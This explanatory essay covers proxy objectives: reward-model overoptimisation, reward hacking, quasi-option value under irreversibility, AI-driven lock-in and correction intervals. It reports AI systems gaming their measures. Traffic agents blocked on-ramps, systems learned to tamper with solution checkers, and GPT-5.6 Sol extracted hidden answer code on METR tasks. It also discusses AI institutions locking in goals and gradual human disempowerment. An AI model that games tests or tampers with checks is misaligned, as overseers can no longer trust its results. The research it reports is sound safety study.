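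Neth's second objection is that Compactness is too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. Every feasible state is at least as good as that bound, including states in which an attribute has fallen without limit, so the set of states that meet the bound is unbounded and therefore not compact. But optimising a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by rescaling x + y to stay between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. The best state and the optimiser's final state are the same as before, but Compactness now fails.

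He proposes two conditions in its place.

*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies that fully optimising the proxy does not lead to the best state. The two-attribute example satisfies the condition because beauty, the unmentioned attribute, is 3.32 in the best state, which is above its lower bound.

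*Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised. With beauty at zero, the best achievable utility is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), where utility is 6, but fails from (2, 2), where it is 4.

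Both conditions depend only on which states are better than which, not on the size of a gain or loss, so both allow a utility function with a floor. Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion, but it gives people something definite to argue about. For the hospitals, they would ask whether every feasible arrangement with the least possible follow-up care would leave patients worse off than today, however short the waits. Doctors can help answer that without writing down a complete measure of health.

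Neth also measures the loss in two ways. Full optimisation of x loses about 2.4 units of utility compared with the best state. Compared with the starting point, it loses 1.75 units when starting from (3, 3) but gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2). The first figure is the most utility worth giving up to measure beauty and optimise true utility instead. The second comparison shows whether it would be better to leave things alone.

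### What the model leaves out

These results describe where the optimiser ends up, not how long it takes to get there. In the two-attribute example, it might spend a century using up the spare resources, with true utility rising throughout, or it might cut beauty to zero in a week. Neth notes that any result about speed would need further assumptions about the path the optimiser takes. Speed matters because people may have time to update the proxy before much harm occurs (see "How often an objective must be corrected"), unless the early losses are permanent (see "Why irreversible decisions make a wrong objective costlier").

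In the model, every move also has a known effect. Neth sketches an extension to uncertain effects, in which each attribute stands for an expected value. The theorems still hold, but true utility can then depend only on those expected values. A planner therefore could not express the view that a flood and a power cut are much worse together than on separate days.

The model also leaves out events outside the optimiser's control. These could stop the optimiser from driving the attributes missing from the proxy to their lower bounds, or make it harder to tell whether the proxy is the cause when things get worse.

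Neth concludes that cost-benefit analysis, when used to make decisions, will often be self-defeating in the long run. That seems too strong for a single appraisal, where officials compare a few options and a minister can overrule the result. The argument is stronger against a fixed formula that shapes thousands of decisions over several decades, or one that a computer optimises directly.

### Measuring the turning point in reward models

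AI developers had often seen answers get worse as they optimised them against a reward model, but measuring the effect would have required a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which they used to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these comparisons, then optimised answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

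The researchers optimised by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the AI system writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. They measured how far each method had moved the answers using d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

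The gold score rose and then fell in both cases, and these formulas fitted it well:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The score returns to zero, that of an unoptimised answer, when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000.

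Officials who score five road schemes and choose the highest are also doing a kind of best-of-n, with a d of about 0.9. For a computer that searched 1,000 tax schedules, d would be 2.4. The comparison is rough, since α and β would differ for an appraisal, but it suggests why the same flawed formula might do little harm when officials choose from a short list and a lot in an automated search.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score suffered less from overoptimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original system had only the same effect as stopping earlier, and did not raise the gold score at a given d. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

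Their experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because it measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the errors human raters can make when they prefer an answer that merely looks right.

### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy would explain disappointment but not decline. Suppose a proxy score is the true score plus independent noise that averages zero, and that both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true score is then

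average + (proxy score − average) × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. A higher proxy score still means a better answer, so on this account more optimisation would always help a little.

Rare but enormous errors are more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 schemes differ in true value by a few million pounds, and a misplaced decimal point adds £500 million to the estimate for one of them. An official who picks the highest estimate will pick that scheme. If the slip was equally likely to affect any scheme, the choice is no better than a random one. Choosing from a short list would probably have avoided the error and found a better scheme.

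Statisticians call such errors *heavy-tailed*. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as the error's tail grows heavier relative to that of the true goal, optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the true goal. If neither the goal nor the error has heavy tails, this dependence doesn't change the kind of effect that results. The paper also gives an example with a heavy-tailed error in which overoptimisation does occur.

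Errors that are independent of true value can at worst make a choice no better than random. Optimisation does worse than random only if it favours bad options. Gao and colleagues think this happens when it produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because the proxy omits something that matters.

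### How much optimisation the data can support

Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train a system directly on the raters' choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods produce the same curve and that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits their results, with another AI model, GPT-4, judging the outputs.

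Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. If K is the smaller, the developer could safely optimise harder. If log M is the smaller, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks making the answers worse.

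The returns to data diminish steeply. When improvement is limited by data, doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Their judge was again an AI model, and they leave a test with human preferences to future work.

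### Proxies that work until someone optimises them

One response to these findings is to look for a proxy that withstands any amount of optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports that earlier researchers found that only rescaled copies of the true reward have this property.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore start from how designers choose proxies in practice, which is by picking a quantity that correlates with the true goal under ordinary behaviour. On a normal motorway, for example, higher average speeds mean shorter journeys. They define *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than ordinary behaviour would have earned. Like Actual Balance, this definition compares the result with the status quo rather than with an ideal.

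In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars were trained to maximise average speed and learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table shows this case and three others. Higher numbers are better, but the rows use different scales.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy optimised with a penalty | True reward optimised |
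|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Counts average speed, not journey time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | Uses a weaker reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not run |

In all four tasks, free optimisation of the proxy did worse than ordinary behaviour. The fifth column shows the best result when the system also paid a penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a limit on this departure can guarantee an improvement:

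true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under ordinary behaviour, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the system has moved from the situations that ordinary behaviour leads to. Both gains are in standard deviations. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain because the right-hand side is negative.

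With the penalty, the systems for traffic control and insulin dosing did nearly as well as when they optimised the true reward, but the penalty helped much less in the pandemic task. Staying near familiar behaviour avoids the worst outcomes, but it doesn't make a system account for political consequences that its objective omits. The results also somewhat overstate what a developer could expect, because the penalty strength was chosen using the true reward, which a developer normally can't see.

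### Recent training runs and a test of ability

The same divergence appears in experiments from 2026 where researchers can check answers directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which an AI system earned separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. The reward stood at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Allowing longer outputs did not help, and the paper attributes the problem to the structure of the reward. This is a single run, but success was measured by accuracy rather than by another model's opinion.

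*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which systems optimised a score based on a checklist. In runs where reward hacking occurred, this score kept rising while a cleaner measure of quality levelled off or fell, but the divergence began at substantially different times. A developer could not safely assume that the score would stay reliable for as long in the next run as it had in the last.

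Some AI systems go further and interfere with the measurement. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) introduces a task in which a system can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or alter the program that checks its solution. Passing the check is the proxy, and a correct solution is the true goal. When as few as 1% of the examples in an early stage of training showed such tampering, systems learned to tamper, and the behaviour reappeared during later reinforcement learning.

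Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their formulas might break down for systems capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, which their own models were not.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, encountered this problem in June 2026 while estimating the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On METR's standard setup, it had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested.

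| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The model's behaviour was the same in each row, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The test shows that the share of tasks passed had become a poor guide to what the model could do, not that optimisation made the model less able. This matters to anyone who uses such a score to decide whether a system is safe to release. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and judged that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading systems at software and research tasks.

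## Why irreversible decisions make a wrong objective costlier

People can correct a wrong objective once they notice the error, but they cannot always undo the damage. In the example of happiness and beauty, optimisation left beauty at zero and true utility at 4.25. If beauty can recover, a corrected objective will raise utility to 6.64, and people lose only what they went without in the meantime. If it cannot, utility stays at 4.25 however good the new objective is.

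Economists have worked out how to value learning more before an irreversible decision, and their method also shows why a planner with a wrong objective may see no reason to wait.

### The origin of quasi-option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that a planner could preserve or develop in either of two periods. Development was permanent, and the planner did not yet know how much the preserved area would be worth in the second period.

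Cost-benefit analysis usually replaces an unknown value with its average. Arrow and Fisher showed that this favours immediate development of an area too much if the planner will know more later, because she can act on what she learns only if she has preserved the area. They used the term *quasi-option value* for the expected gain from being able to use later information when an irreversible step is postponed.

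Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, used the simpler name, option value. In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised a related option value, which came from finance, and economists then disagreed over whether it was the same thing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the two by asking what a planner can expect if she preserves the area now:

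- Vⁿ(0) is the value of preserving it if she must develop now or never.
- Vᵖ(0) is the value of preserving it if she can still develop later but will learn nothing in between.
- Vˡ(0) is the value of preserving it if she will learn what the area is worth before she chooses again.

Developing now has the same value, V(1), in all three cases, because it leaves nothing to choose later. Traeger then defines three differences:

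NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0)

SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)

QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)

NPV is the ordinary net present value. SOV, the *simple option value*, is what the freedom to develop later is worth without any news. QOV is the quasi-option value, which is what the news adds. The planner should develop now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV

By definition, SOV and QOV add up to Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), so the inequality holds exactly when V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0).

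### A valley with an uncertain value

Suppose a planner can turn a wild valley into farmland, which would yield 40 now and 60 later. Leaving the valley wild yields 10 now. Its later value depends on whether biologists find plants there that are useful in medicine. There is a 0.4 chance that they will, in which case the wild valley will be worth 150 later. Otherwise it will be worth 10. The biologists will report before the later period begins. Farming would destroy the plants permanently. All figures are present values.

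| Plan | Now | Later, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm now | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Keep wild for good | 10 | 66 | 76 |
| Keep wild now, farm later | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Keep wild now, choose after the report | 10 | 96 | 106 |

In the last row, the planner keeps the valley wild if the biologists find something and farms it if they do not, so the later average is 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 60 = 96.

The net present value of farming now is 100 − 76 = 24, so an ordinary appraisal would recommend it. The simple option value is zero because, without the report, the planner would later do better to keep the valley wild (66) than to farm it (60). The quasi-option value is 106 − 76 = 30. Since 24 is less than 30, she should wait.

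Waiting is better by 6 on average, but it can leave the planner worse off. If she waits, she ends up with 160 instead of 100 if the biologists find useful plants, but only 70 if they find nothing. Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures how much waiting adds on average to the best choice available without it, so here it is 6.

The quasi-option value cannot be negative, since a planner can always ignore new information. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) makes this point in reply to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. If farming yielded 50 now instead of 40, the quasi-option value would still be 30, but the net present value would be 34 and the planner should farm at once. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible step.

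Whether to wait also depends on how long the evidence takes to arrive. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its net present value is 1. Waiting delays both the cost and the return, which multiplies the project's value by a discount factor β. The simple option value is β and the quasi-option value is β/2, so together they exceed the net present value, and waiting is right, if β is above two-thirds. The evidence would therefore have to arrive within just under 12 years at the standard British discount rate of 3.5% a year, or within six years at 7%. People who disagree about the discount rate may therefore also disagree about how long to wait for evidence.

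### How a wrong objective removes the reason to wait

Suppose the planner's formula omits medicinal plants, so it values the wild valley at 10 in the later period whatever the biologists find. The table compares this formula with the correct values and with a formula that uses the correct average of 66 but treats it as certain.

| | Correct values | Later wild value always 10 | Later wild value always 66 |
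|---|---|---|---|
| Net present value of farming now | 24 | 80 | 24 |
| Simple option value | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Quasi-option value | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Apparent gain from waiting | 6 | −30 | −24 |
| Decision | Wait | Farm now | Farm now |

With the omission, the net present value rises to 80. The simple option value rises to 50, because the planner expects to farm the valley later if she doesn't farm it now. The quasi-option value falls to zero because no report could change her plan, so her objective gives her no reason to wait for information about the value it omits.

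The formula in the last column uses the right average and correctly calculates how much better farming is than permanent preservation, yet the planner still makes the wrong choice. Fisher and Hanemann warn that analysts often replace uncertain quantities with their averages, and that this causes errors when the decision could wait until the facts are known.

The omission also reduces what the planner will pay for research. Fisher and Hanemann point out that someone usually has to pay for information. If the valley's biologists needed funding, a planner with correct values would pay up to 6 for their survey, since without it she could farm at once and get 100. The planner whose formula has no entry for medicinal plants would pay nothing, so her error would stop the research most likely to reveal it.

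A similar problem can arise when an AI developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer's objective includes downloads and revenue but not misuse, another month of misuse testing looks like a delay with no benefit. The developer may still run the tests because a law or its own safety policy requires them.

In the original theory, Arrow and Fisher described quasi-option value as a correction equivalent to a tax on development. A tax of 30 would reduce the value of farming now from 100 to 70, below the 76 from keeping the valley wild. But a planner who calculated the tax using the formula with the omission would set it at zero, so adding a line for quasi-option value as another benefit of the wild valley would not correct the appraisal.

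OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, likewise treats quasi-option value as the difference in value between a decision that takes account of later learning and one that doesn't, rather than as a separate kind of benefit. Anyone who can calculate it correctly therefore already knows what to do. A planner who suspects that her formula omits something needs a reason to wait that comes from outside the formula, for example from the procedures described under "Checks before an irreversible decision".

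### When the planner can undo the decision

Suppose instead that the planner can restore the valley after farming it, at a cost of c, and that the restored valley is as good as the original. If the biologists find useful plants, restoring the valley gives her 150 − c instead of 60 from farming, so she will restore it if c is below 90. Farming first is then worth

40 + 0.4 × (150 − c) + 0.6 × 60 = 136 − 0.4c

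Waiting is worth 106, so farming first is better if c is below 75. If c is between 75 and 90, waiting is better, although the planner would restore the valley if she had already farmed it. If c is above 90, restoring the valley would cost more than it gained, so farming is irreversible in practice even if restoration is physically possible.

When c is zero, farming first is worth 136, which is 30 more than waiting. The 30 is the difference between the 40 from farming now and the 10 from keeping the valley wild now. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* reaches the same conclusion about business investment. When a firm can fully reverse an investment, uncertainty about the future does not affect its timing, and the firm only has to compare current returns with current costs.

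All this assumes that the planner notices when she should change course, because being able to undo a decision has no value to her if she never finds the error. If her formula still values the wild valley at 10 after the biologists report a find, she will keep farming and end up with 100, even if restoration is free.

Waiting has the same weakness. Suppose a law forces this planner to leave the valley wild until the biologists report. If nobody has corrected her formula by then, she will farm the valley anyway and end up with 70, which is 30 less than if she had farmed it at once. The next table shows the average results, measured by the correct values, for different chances that someone corrects the formula in time.

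| Chance of correction | Compulsory wait | Farm now, no restoration | Farm now, restoration costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 88 | 100 | 114 |
| 100% | 106 | 100 | 128 |

Without restoration, a compulsory wait is better than farming now only if the chance of correction is above five in six. A larger possible loss would justify waiting even with a lower chance of correction. A hold point is worth more when someone uses the time to test the objective (see "Detecting that an objective is wrong").

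### When waiting does damage of its own

In the valley, waiting costs some farm income but causes no permanent harm. Climate policy is harder because both action and delay can be irreversible. A government that postpones emissions cuts avoids spending on equipment it might not need and could not resell for what it paid, but greenhouse gases build up in the meantime and cause warming that later governments cannot reverse. According to the OECD chapter, the analysis has to include both the unrecoverable spending and the irreversible warming.

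A wrong objective can exaggerate the case for delay. Climate models that measure damage only as lost output include the full cost of equipment for cutting emissions but understate the harm to poor regions. A planner who used such a model would worry too much about wasting money on equipment and too little about permanent warming. She might justify the delay by citing quasi-option value, the benefit of waiting for more information before making an irreversible decision.

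Delay is also pointless if the government will learn nothing before it has to decide again. According to the OECD chapter, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some climate catastrophes. Even then, waiting helps if research will narrow the range of plausible probabilities.

### When only action brings the news

People can learn some facts only by acting. An oil company cannot be sure a field is worth exploiting until it drills. Freeman pointed out that, in such cases, the prospect of learning favours some development over none. Fisher and Hanemann agree but think such cases are less common in environmental policy, where the main uncertainty is usually about what development would destroy. For example, biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without felling it.

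How much action is needed to learn the value also matters. Suppose the planner can learn the wild valley's value only by farming a tenth of it, and all values are proportional to area. That tenth is worth 10, and the other nine-tenths, which she can decide how to use after learning the value, are worth 0.9 × 106 = 95.4. The total of 105.4 is better than farming the whole valley at once (100) or leaving it all wild and learning nothing (76). Even if she had to farm half the valley to find out, the total would be 103.

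In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano (2010) analyse the more realistic case in which a larger trial makes news more likely, but news may also arrive without a trial. They call the extra value of learning through action the *testing value*. It can even increase preservation, because a planner who would otherwise develop everything may develop only part.

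AI developers face the same choice when some harms appear only in use. A developer can offer a system to a small group of users, keep the weights on its own computers and withdraw the system if something goes wrong. This resembles farming a tenth of the valley, except that the developer can usually undo most of a limited release. Publishing the weights would also reveal how people misuse them, but the developer could no longer act on what it learned.

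### When the prospect of news does not favour caution

When a decision cannot be undone, the prospect of better information tends to justify committing less now. This is called the *irreversibility effect*. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved it for decisions that are all or nothing, or whose benefits are proportional to the amount developed. It can fail when a planner can choose any amount and the benefits are not proportional to it.

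In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein described a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines. If they can't, the firm buys more, because if the price turned out to be high, extra workers would be of little use without machines.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that exceptions to the irreversibility effect are rarer than they seem. Other economists had identified conditions that guarantee the effect and concluded that it fails without them. Narain and colleagues construct a case in which it holds without one of those conditions. They also do not accept the firm with machines as a true exception, because they object to treating the smallest investment as the most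 flexible choice in every model. They accept two other exceptions but consider them special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

None of these exceptions applies to the planner's decision about farming the valley or a developer's decision about publishing a complete set of model weights, because both decisions are all or nothing.

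Another limit is that uncertainty about what people not yet born will value is not in itself a reason to conserve. *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) models a planner who is using up a fixed stock of a resource such as oil, which people may come to value more or less at some unknown date. If the possible rise and fall balance out, so that the expected strength of the preference stays the same, the planner should use the oil exactly as if tastes would never change.

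This is because the news would not change what anyone did with the remaining oil. If every barrel became 50% more valuable in every future year, the best way to spread the barrels over time would be the same as before. In the valley, by contrast, the biologists' report changes the later decision. When people value the remaining stock as well as its use, as they would with a forest, Beltratti and colleagues find that uncertainty can justify keeping more or less of the stock, depending on how tastes are likely to change.

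### How much the value of waiting matters in practice

Few researchers have measured quasi-option value in real decisions. Albers, Fisher and Hanemann (1995), in *Valuation and Management of Tropical Forests*, applied the theory to Khao Yai National Park in Thailand. They divided the park and a small adjoining area into four plots. In each of three 12-year periods, a manager could preserve a plot, allow limited farming and gathering, or develop it permanently for agriculture and eucalyptus plantations. The value of preservation depended partly on whether the park still had a viable population of wild elephants and on how many tourists came.

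The researchers compared a manager who used average values throughout with one who expected to learn the value of preservation at the start of each period. The two agreed on three of the plots. On the other, a 1,043-square-kilometre plot at the centre of the park, the manager who used averages chose development, while the one who expected to learn chose preservation. Being able to use the new information was worth only 1.6% of the park's total value, but it determined whether about half the parkland was preserved. The researchers caution that their data were rough and the exercise was illustrative.

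*Forest Conservation in Costa Rica* (Bulte, van Soest and colleagues, 2002) examines how much rainforest the country should keep when the future benefits of conservation are uncertain but rising. Uncertainty substantially affected the incentive to conserve, but the upward trend in benefits mattered more, and so did payments from other countries for the benefits they receive from the forest. The OECD chapter concludes from this study that getting ordinary values right, including benefits abroad, affects such decisions considerably more than quasi-option value does.

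In the valley example, suppose a discovery would make the wild valley worth 1,500 instead of 150. The quasi-option value is still 30, because the report is useful only when the planner learns from it that she can safely farm, and the gain in that case is unchanged. But farming now has a net present value of −516, down from 24. If the planner knew that a discovery could be worth 1,500, she would leave the valley alone without needing the theory of quasi-option value. If her formula omitted the plants, she would still farm it and lose an average of 546 compared with waiting.

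The value of waiting therefore decides close cases, while large omissions do most of their harm through the ordinary total of costs and benefits. Other evidence suggests that people sometimes highly value the chance to learn. The OECD chapter describes a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Their answers implied that the cost of committing at once, instead of waiting a year to learn more, was over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. The sample was small, and the choice was hypothetical.

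### Degrees of irreversibility

Most decisions are partly reversible. A cleared forest, for instance, may grow back with different plants and animals, and the OECD chapter even mentions the possibility that scientists will one day recreate extinct species. Albers and colleagues rank the uses of tropical forest partly by how well the forest recovers. Gathering fruit and rubber does little lasting damage. Traditional farmers clear small plots, then leave them to regenerate for 20 to 30 years. Large plantations exhaust the soil, and tough grasses then crowd out young trees. Mines and dams are probably the hardest to reverse.

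The table sets some of these uses beside decisions about AI systems. The rows match only roughly.

| Difficulty of undoing | Use of land | Decision about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gathering fruit in a standing forest | Changing the reward model before the next training run |
| Moderate | Clearing small plots that the forest can reclaim | Reorganising an office's work around one system |
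| High | Planting eucalyptus on poor soil | Selling a system whose outputs rivals use to train their own |
| Permanent | Driving a species to extinction | Publishing a model's weights |

The cost of undoing a decision includes more than money. A plot that takes 30 years to recover shelters less wildlife and gives less protection against floods throughout that time, and a full estimate of c should include these losses. A planner whose objective omits wildlife will therefore also underestimate c, and may treat a decision as reversible because she has counted only the cost of replanting.

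Albers and colleagues show that a wider choice does not always make information more valuable, so the step that leaves the most options open may not be the safest. Suppose two conditions are equally likely. Option Y yields 5 in the first and 15 in the second, while option Z yields 10 and 12. A planner who doesn't know which condition holds does best by choosing Z, which yields 11 on average. Learning the condition beforehand lets the planner choose Z in the first and Y in the second, which raises the average to 12.5, so the information is worth 1.5.

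If the planner also has option X, which pays 9 and 14, she would choose it without news, for an average of 11.5. With news, she would still get 12.5, so the news is now worth only 1. The extra option reduces what she gains from waiting, although it does not make her worse off. Officials therefore have to estimate what they would do with each option, not just count how many remain.

### Decisions that remove the ability to correct later ones

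A planner who farms this valley can still decide differently about the next one, but some decisions take away that freedom. Suppose a government binds its successors to the formula that always values wild land at 10, and they face 50 valleys like this one. Each decision loses an average of 6 compared with waiting, for a total of 300, although the loss on any single valley would have seemed small. A developer that gives up the ability to stop or change its AI system takes the same kind of risk. The off-switch calculation under "Correcting AI systems between training runs" has the same form as the valley calculation.

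Writers on the long-term future use *lock-in* to mean a state of the world that people can no longer change, or that will persist for a very long time. *What is lock-in?* traces the idea through books by two philosophers. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book considers how one group or AI system might gain enough power to decide humanity's future. William MacAskill's 2022 book discusses the lock-in of values. One of his examples is the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of competing philosophies in ancient China. Confucianism later became the official doctrine and remained influential for some two thousand years, but governments with other ideas eventually replaced imperial China.

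Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, might make lock-in last far longer. Past regimes changed partly because rulers died and their successors wanted different things. An institution run by AI systems could store an exact statement of its goals, keep many copies of it and check whether its members follow it. If the institution were also powerful enough to defeat every rival, they argue, it could pursue those goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it is bound to happen.

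Such an institution would also preserve the errors in its objective. It might learn that people valued something the objective omitted and still have no reason to change. In Traeger's terms, all later information would have a quasi-option value of zero by the institution's own measure, as the biologists' report did for the planner with the wrong formula.

The argument holds only if developers can give AI systems lasting goals, which the evidence on reward models suggests is difficult, and if one institution or alliance keeps control of the world. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky called the idea one of the weakest points in his own essays about AI. He described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden and his co-authors have since made a detailed argument, but nobody can test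 how stable an institution would be over a million years.

People could also lose control without any one group taking it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and firms serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a firm needs workers and customers. If AI systems take over much of this work, governments and firms will have less reason to respond to strikes, boycotts or votes. Each replacement of people by AI may be sensible on its own and easy to reverse at the time, but together these replacements could leave people unable to reverse any of them.

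This would be hard to prevent with hold points, because no single step would look irreversible. But people could resist by owning shares in the AI systems, voting to tax the income they generate, and using AI advisers to monitor officials and firms. Kulveit and colleagues worry that competition would weaken these protections too, because a country or firm that kept people in charge might fall behind one that did not. How far this would go is uncertain and depends partly on whether voters act while governments still need them.

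A public body can keep some of its decisions reversible at a known price. For example, a benefits office that hands its routine claims to an AI system could dismiss its caseworkers, or it could keep enough of them on staff and in practice to take the work back. Keeping them would mean paying their salaries, but it would make the decision cheaper to undo. In the valley example, reducing the cost of reversal from 90 to 20 is worth 28 to a planner who is certain to notice an error, 14 if she has an even chance of noticing, and nothing if she never will.

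## How often an objective must be corrected

The results on incomplete objectives so far assume that nobody changes the objective once optimisation has begun. In the second half of their paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a person step in at regular intervals. The correction interval, which they call δ, is the time between two interventions. At each intervention the person looks at everything that has happened so far, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. The system pursues its latest proxy until the next intervention.

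### Why a short interval may not be enough

If the person knows only that the system will raise proxy utility, Proposition 3 shows that her best choice for the worst case is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. The proof uses a system that raises an attribute in the proxy at a rate of ε while an attribute the proxy omits falls at a rate of 1/ε. In the example of happiness and beauty, both start at 3. If ε is 0.01 a day, beauty falls by 100 a day and reaches zero after about 43 minutes, when happiness has risen by 0.0003. However short the interval, a small enough ε does the same damage within it.

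Such a system wastes nearly everything it takes from beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* optimiser, which never makes a change if a smaller one would achieve the same proxy utility. An efficient recommendation system may still reduce the diversity of content, but only to gain revenue or engagement. The assumption excludes carelessness, such as that of a road builder who lets soil wash into a river and kills the fish without making the road any cheaper. Real organisations and AI systems are sometimes careless, so the guarantees below are too optimistic in practice.

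### The region where a proxy is reliable

The next result depends on the *sensitivity* of each attribute, which is roughly how much true utility rises when a little more of the available resources goes to that attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the level of the attribute, U is true utility and C measures the resources used. In the example, each extra unit of happiness uses twice as many resources as the last, so its sensitivity halves with every unit. At (2, 4), where all resources are in use, the sensitivity of happiness is 0.36 and that of beauty is 0.09.

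Theorem 3 applies when the proxy can include J attributes and the J attributes with the highest sensitivities are all strictly above the rest. If the person includes those attributes and scores them as true utility would with everything else held at its present level, there is a region around the present state in which an efficient optimiser that raises proxy utility also raises true utility. Within that region, the optimiser moves resources from omitted attributes to included ones, which matter more at the margin. Further away, diminishing returns can make the omitted attributes matter more.

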